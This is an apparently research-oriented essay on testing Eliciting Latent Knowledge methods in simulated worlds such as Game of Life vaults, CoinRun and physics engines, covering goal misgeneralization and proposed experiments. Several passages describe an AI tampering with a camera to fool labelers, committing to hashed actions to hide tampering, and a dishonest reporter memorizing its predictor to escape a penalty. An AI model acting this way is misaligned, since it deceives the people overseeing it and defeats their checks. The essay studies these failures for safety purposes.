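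The 2021 report sets borrowing aside. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if developers prevented it, a reporter could model people on its own, and that this could still be simpler than translating. They consider a reporter that does this the harder problem, and expect a solution to need something other than simplicity. The problem can also arise in any domain, even if the predictor knows nothing about people.

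The report's reasons for ignoring borrowing are good if you want a method that works in the worst case, but they don't justify leaving it out of experiments. An experiment measures how often training produces an imitator, and a ready-made model of the labeler could make that much more common.

Including people in the predictor's world might conceivably make an honest reporter easier to train instead. One proposal in the report rewards reporters whose translation reveals a lot about the predictor, so that the two can be described more briefly together than separately. This reward helps little if the predictor already has a short description, as in the Game of Life. A real predictor's description can't be that short, because its starting conditions have to include what people are like. But Christiano and colleagues doubt that this changes much, because the honest reporter and the one that simulates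 the human both contain a full account of how the human answers questions, so both reveal the same amount about the human part of the predictor.

Simulated worlds that leave out people usually also leave out the camera as a physical object. Xu left out both and thought including them would make the problem harder. The sensors in the Alignment Research Center's glider example are also "supernatural", because they report on their cells without being made of cells. If the sensors were built inside the grid, a machine made of live cells could convince the scientists that a glider had passed when none had.

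A researcher could put part of this back into a gridworld by adding a guard who sees the same pictures as the labeler. The guard sounds an alarm when a picture shows an empty pedestal and otherwise keeps walking. To predict the guard's movements, the predictor has to represent what the guard believes, which is also what the labeler believes. Training reporters with and without the guard would show how much difference it makes when a reporter can reuse the predictor's model of those beliefs.

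### Looking for the crossover

If the complexity argument is right, making the truth more complicated should push training toward imitation, and making the labeler more complicated should push it away from imitation. Researchers can test this in worlds of moderate size, but they have to vary the two separately because the effects are opposed.

The Game of Life is a convenient way to do this. A square of four live cells, called a block, doesn't change as long as nothing touches it. Let a diamond be one particular arrangement of m blocks, each at least two cells from the next, and let a fake be any other such arrangement. The camera measures only the number of live cells, so its reading is a constant 4m for both a diamond and a fake.

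The predictor receives the camera readings and the actions that placed the blocks. In some episodes a glider hits the object, and how the cell count then changes depends on the object's arrangement, so representing the arrangement can improve the predictor's predictions. The training questions cover only diamonds and objects whose camera readings differ from those of diamonds, so every label is correct. Fakes with the same readings as diamonds appear only in the test, where the labeler calls them diamonds.

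The researcher makes the labeler more complicated by adding k other types of object that look like a diamond in a single reading but flicker, grow or shrink in their own ways over time. The labeler must know all k types to answer correctly, so an imitator must learn them too. A translator still needs only the arrangement of the diamond.

The researcher could use m = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and k = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Ten training runs for each combination would make 200 runs. Each run's score is the share of fakes that the reporter labels as diamonds. A ceiling reporter for each combination would show whether the predictor still represents the arrangement when m is large.

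Before training any reporter on the labeler's answers, the researcher should also estimate the size of the smallest network that can recover the true answers from the predictor's activity, and the size of the smallest that can reproduce the labeler's answers, including its mistakes about fakes. The researcher can then use these sizes to predict where the crossover should be. Without that prediction, the researcher could too easily explain any result afterwards by saying that one reporter must have been simpler.

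If the argument is right, reporters should switch from honesty to imitation as m grows, and the value of m at which they switch should rise with k. If they switch at the same m for every k, the difficulty of translation matters but the labeler's complexity doesn't, and it is wrong to explain the switch by comparing the two.

One more variation could separate the effect of description length from that of computing time. A diamond made of 64 copies of the same four-block design takes little more space to describe than a single copy, but checking it means looking at all 256 blocks. Description length is the better explanation if reporters treat this diamond like a small one, while computing time matters more if they treat it like any other arrangement of 256 blocks.

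A crossover at 64 blocks would not show the size at which a real predictor becomes dangerous. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works for tidy Bayes nets of up to 10^9 parameters might keep working for a messy real system of up to 10^12, because most of the real system's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. If honest and imitating reporters both appear regardless of m and k, then simplicity doesn't determine which one appears, and the small size of a vault would be no reason to dismiss an honest result from it.

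## Are simulated worlds too regular for results to carry over?

A world is regular if a few fixed patterns account for nearly everything that varies in it. A simulated world can be huge and still regular, like the Game of Life, so a researcher can enlarge a world without making it less regular. A vault with a million identical rooms, for example, contains little that a vault with one room doesn't. A drawer in a real kitchen is small, but it may stick because of damp wood, a bent rail or a jammed fork, and nobody has a complete list of the causes.

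Models learn the patterns in their training world, including some the designer never noticed. The clearest evidence comes from agents that play a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that tests whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates a nearly unlimited number of levels with different obstacles. The agent always starts at the far left, the coin is always at the far right, and reaching the coin earns the only reward.

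Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

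Varied obstacles did not prevent this, because the coin was still always at the right-hand end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to seek coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until that region was quite large.

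In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few training levels that separate the true goal from its stand-in may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average, so training that stops within ε of the best average score can produce that agent if α is no larger than ε. In their gridworlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until the share of separating levels reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third.

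In a vault, "the picture shows a diamond" is a proxy for "the diamond is there". New floor plans and robbers in different clothes never separate the two, just as CoinRun's varied obstacles never separate the coin from the end of the level. Training on cases that do separate them is harder for a vault. CoinRun rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is, but a researcher who makes 2% of the training cases ones where the picture and the diamond disagree has to take the true labels from the simulator's log, which the developers of a real vault don't have.

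Unlabeled examples may help a little. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels with displaced coins, without reward information there. It went back for a coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

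### When the program already has a variable for the answer

In a typical simulated vault, the researcher stores the diamond's position as a variable and then asks for that position, usually with the same concept in mind both times. If the predictor learns something like the program's own variables, a direct translator has almost nothing to translate, which biases the test toward honest results.

Such a test leaves out ontology mismatch, where the AI's concepts differ from human ones. The Game of Life can reproduce one kind, though, between tiny parts and whole objects. Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI that forecasts social trends from principles that never mention what any individual believes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract versions of human ones and may have no short explanation. A messy mismatch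 is harder to build on purpose because it comes from the predictor's concepts rather than the rules of the world.

But a predictor can be messier than the world it predicts. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models of planetary orbits had learned task-specific heuristics rather than Newton's law, although the simulated planets followed that law exactly. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational force failed to emerge in the model's internal representations even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens (units of data), for reasons that were still unclear. A variable that is cleanly defined in the program may therefore not be cleanly represented in the predictor.

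Researchers can test for this bias by asking about properties that no variable stores. A physics engine stores the position and mass of every crate in a stack, but not whether the stack would fall if someone bumped it. The researcher can find out by copying the state, applying a standard push and watching what happens. In a gridworld, the researcher might ask whether the robber is trapped, and a program can answer by searching for a path to the edge. To create disagreement cases, the researcher can have the picture show an unlocked door as locked.

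The researcher should train a separate ceiling reporter for each question, because the predictor may never have needed to compute which robbers are trapped. If the ceiling reporters do well on both questions, but the ordinary reporter is honest about positions and repeats the labeler's mistakes about trapped robbers, then its honesty about positions probably depended on the match between variable and question.

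"Trapped" still has a short definition. For a concept like "damaged", the researcher could show people the complete state from every side and treat their judgment as the correct answer. Their judgment would be less certain than a log, but it would address questions more like those people ask about real rooms.

### Tampering from a designer's list

If one person writes every way to tamper, the hidden cases may share features with the crude ones. A reporter may then flag the hidden cases by those shared features, and the test would overstate how good the reporter is. Roger and colleagues warn that generating their Python vaults from templates might create unrealistic patterns, and that a technique might succeed there by exploiting patterns very different from those in realistic data.

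The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines the hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. The hope has some basis, because an AI that fakes a camera image has to specify what the camera will show, and a slightly different specification would produce an impossible image that reveals the tampering. That failed attempt would share most of its steps with a successful one.

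In the counterexample, an AI first commits to a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its own power if it does anything else. Changing one later action then results in no tampering, so there are no similar action sequences with visible tampering to learn from. A less exotic version is a chaotic environment, in which a small change at step 17 alters what is possible at step 140.

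A list of simple tricks can also make a bad detection rule look good. Suppose the rule flags a state as suspicious if a short series of actions from there would reveal something wrong. In the Center's example, tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Tampering for 200 steps takes 10 steps to undo, so the rule catches it. Tampering for 1,100 steps takes 100 steps to undo, which is no shorter than tampering with an untouched room. The most thoroughly altered room therefore looks no more suspicious than a normal one. The rule would never fail in a simulated world where every trick is quick.

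One test is to leave a whole kind of tampering out of the reporter's training data instead of a single trick. A researcher might group the tricks into those that block the camera, those that replace the diamond and those that alter the video feed, then leave out one group. The test would be much easier for the reporter if the training data lacked only one design of screen and included five others.

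The predictor's own training data, which needs no labels, still has to include the held-out group. If it contains no replaced diamonds, a wrong report may only show that the predictor didn't recognize one. The researcher should also report each group's score separately. A reporter that scores 0.95 on two groups and 0.50 on the third averages 0.80, which hides that it was guessing on the third.

A search can find tampering that nobody thought to group. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that searches for levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible. Some versions of the adversary store and replay these levels, and others also edit them to make new ones. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the same corner, so an agent could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Every version of the adversary prevented this when only 1%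 of the original levels distinguished the two goals, while training on random levels required about 10%. An editing adversary with exact regret scores prevented it even at one level in 100,000. It could succeed with no such levels at the start if its edits could create them.

For a vault, the researcher would search for episodes in which the reporter answers "safe" but the log records a theft, and would keep them out of the reporter's training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could train on what their adversary found because they assumed a reliable reward for the true goal in every level. Their results also show that search quality matters. In a task with keys and chests, an adversary that edited levels and had to estimate regret from experience did worse than random levels.

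The search also needs a world that allows strategies its designers didn't plan. If a controller can only wait, lower a cage or raise a screen, the search will rediscover the screen. A physics engine allows more strategies, including ones that exploit its glitches. Suppose an engine checks for collisions 60 times a second and a wall is 5 centimeters thick. A small object moving faster than 3 meters per second can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, so the engine never registers a collision. A controller could discover how to fling the diamond out of the room this way, although no designer listed this as an action.

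Glitches, however, make the truth harder to define. If the diamond ends up half inside the pedestal, the log gives its exact coordinates but doesn't settle whether it is "on" the pedestal. Researchers should leave out such episodes because the question has no clear answer. A glitch is also perfectly repeatable, so a reporter trained on many examples of one could learn to recognize it too.

### A renderer that repeats itself

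In the invented gridworld vault, a robber always comes and a raised screen always shows the same picture of an empty room, so that picture reveals that the screen is up. A reporter could learn to recognize the picture without using anything the predictor has worked out about the diamond, which would make the reporter look more honest than it is.

An exact renderer can also bias the test the other way, by making the labeler easier to imitate. If the labeler always answers "safe" to one arrangement of pixels, a reporter can imitate the labeler by recognizing that arrangement. A real labeler would be harder to imitate because they would see thousands of slightly different pictures of a diamond.

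Models seem particularly likely to rely on color. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When they later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. If a simulated world draws every fake diamond in a slightly different shade from the real ones, a reporter may learn to detect the shade instead of whether the diamond is real.

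A researcher can check for such traces by training a classifier that sees only the pictures, using the log to label each episode's diamond as safe or stolen. The last picture in every episode should show a diamond. If the classifier beats chance on new episodes, the pictures contain clues that the labeler missed. Some of these clues may be realistic. A looped video would repeat the same noise in every cycle, while a camera pointed at a photograph would add new noise to each frame. The researcher should decide which kind of fake the vault contains and add the noise before inserting a looped video or after inserting a photograph.

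The other test is to change the renderer. The researcher trains the predictor on pictures from several renderers, with different colors, lighting and camera angles, but gives the reporter labels for pictures from only one. If the reporter's answers in disagreement cases get worse under the other renderers while the ceiling reporter's don't, the reporter was relying on how the labeled pictures looked.

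### What video models learn from tidy footage

These tests assume that a predictor trained in a regular world learns how the world works, and not just what its episodes look like. Research on video models gives mixed evidence for this. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on footage from a two-dimensional world with exact physical laws. It found that in new situations the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a law. Color mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem.

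Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, asked three video generators for simple scenes with particular physical constants, such as the strength of gravity. Where the motion was clear enough to measure, two of the three produced smooth, believable motion with the wrong constant. The random seed that started each video determined the constant, and the requested value had no measurable effect. One generator made balls bounce with almost no loss of energy, however bouncy they were supposed to be, although only a quarter of those clips contained measurable motion. Khanbayov and Kurban note that their bare scenes are very different from the generators' training footage. Tests with such simple scenes can therefore underrate a model trained on more complicated footage.

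The best evidence on the other side comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They further trained six video generators on 5,206 rendered clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Every clip showed the lamp from the side against a black background, and the training rewarded only matching the video. A real pendulum's period increases with the width of its swing, and is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees. The nonlinear terms behind this effect accounted for just 0.74% of the squared movement in the training clips, but five of the six models reproduced the effect when given two seconds of earlier motion.

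Most of the models failed when given only a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees. One left the lamp hanging motionless at an angle, although it swung the lamp correctly when given the two seconds of motion. It had learned the law of motion but couldn't work out the lamp's state from one picture. Only a model called Wan usually succeeded from a single picture. Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion, although its extra training had used only rendered lamps. Its earlier training had included other video, but none of the six models could produce a normal swing before the extra training.

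Very regular footage can teach a law that carries over to a less regular scene. When a predictor fails in a new scene, the researcher should show it more of the preceding footage before concluding that it never learned the law. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models did worse on real cases than on simulated ones governed by the same laws, and attributes the drop mainly to trouble recognizing and tracking objects in realistic footage. A predictor may still hold knowledge that a reporter could read even when its output looks impossible. Esmati and colleagues found signs of physical plausibility inside models whose own videos broke the same laws.

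### From simulation to real robots

Roboticists have long trained policies in simulation and moved them to real robots, where the policies tend to do worse because the two environments don't match. A common remedy is domain randomization, which varies the physical parameters and sensor noise during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. This worked for the robot arm of Pinto and colleagues, but He and colleagues note that it typically trades some performance for robustness and can make a policy too cautious. A reporter trained on pictures with many kinds of distortion might likewise learn to hedge every answer.

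He et al. also analyze how much a robot loses by not having the privileged state. The loss can be small if the robot's history of observations and actions nearly determines the hidden facts. This history does determine them in the gridworld vault, because the robber always arrives at the same step, whereas real robbers' arrival times vary. Randomizing the arrival time would show how much of a reporter's success depended on this regularity.

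The success of robots trained in simulation is weak evidence that reporters will transfer to the real world, because anyone can see whether a robot has picked up a block. Reporters matter most where people can't check their answers, so researchers have no real-world score to compare with the simulated one. They can partly test transfer by training a reporter in one physics engine and testing it in another written by different people. Both engines keep logs that researchers can check the reporter's answers against, and the second engine has different glitches, rendering methods and design habits.

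### Worlds generated by neural networks

Neural networks can now generate worlds that look much less repetitive than a gridworld. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Genie, a system trained on large amounts of video. An encoder compresses the current picture into a list of numbers z_t. Given an action a_t, a network F then computes

z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t),

and a decoder turns the result into the next picture. The tutorial points out that F is not a physical model derived from any environment.

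Such a world has no logged true state. The researcher can save every z_t, but no entry records whether a diamond is behind a screen. To find out, the researcher would have to interpret numbers that a network learned to use for prediction, which is the problem the test was supposed to help solve. The question may not even have an answer. If the camera turns away from a diamond and shows an empty pedestal when it turns back, nothing in the program determines when the diamond disappeared, or whether it was ever there in the meantime.

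A system can combine a game engine with a video model, so that the engine keeps the world's state and a neural network draws the pictures. The engine logs where the diamond is, and the network draws the scene in a less predictable style. If the network leaves out an object that the engine has placed in view, the picture is misleading in a way nobody scripted. These mistakes would be more varied than a designer's list, though no agent would have chosen them to fool the labeler.

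### Does failure in a tidy world settle the matter?

Christiano and colleagues would object to much of this concern. They develop ideas as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. If the breaker finds one plausible case, the builder has to revise or replace the method. They don't expect the messiness of a realistic AI to make honest reporting easier, and write that "if anything we think it would be harder." A messy predictor would probably still use something like tidy inference in places. On this view, if a method produces a human simulator in a gridworld, that counts against the method even if the gridworld is unrealistic.

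Their argument is about messy predictors, but it also applies to messy worlds if a messy world mainly makes the predictor messier. It is strongest when the failure would occur in any world, for example because the labels never distinguish what is true from what the labeler believes.

Some failures do depend on how regular the simulated world is. For example, one proposal rewards reporters whose translation reveals a lot about the predictor, but this helps little when the predictor has a short description. One version of the proposal penalizes a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor, while a direct translator would output gibberish if attached to a different predictor.

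A dishonest reporter can escape the penalty by memorizing its own predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor against the memorized copy, gives nonsense if something doesn't match, and otherwise answers as a human simulator would. It then works with only one predictor, as the direct translator does. If the predictor is a short set of physical laws that takes 1,000 bits to write down, memorizing it adds about 1,000 bits to the reporter. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, memorizing it adds about a trillion, and training may favor the direct translator instead.

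Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. The failure still rules it out as a method that has to work with every possible predictor. Developers with one particular system would first want to know whether their predictor is simple enough for this failure to occur.

A researcher can test whether a failure depends on the world's regularity by gradually adding irregular details. Suppose the vault's floor has 10,000 tiles, and each makes the robber slip in one of four directions, chosen at random once and then fixed. Recording the directions takes 2 bits per tile, or 20,000 bits, and a predictor has to learn them to forecast the robber's path. The question about the diamond stays the same. If the penalty fails on a plain floor but works once enough tiles are slippery, the failure depended on regularity. If it fails on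 every floor, the objection that the world was too regular is much weaker.

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels helped so much because the game rewarded the agent for getting the coin, not for reaching the end. The result therefore doesn't show that failures in regular worlds are easy to fix. Slippery tiles, new lighting and unpredictable robbers would make a vault less regular, but a human simulator would still fit all of the labels if the labeler's answer matched the truth in every training episode.
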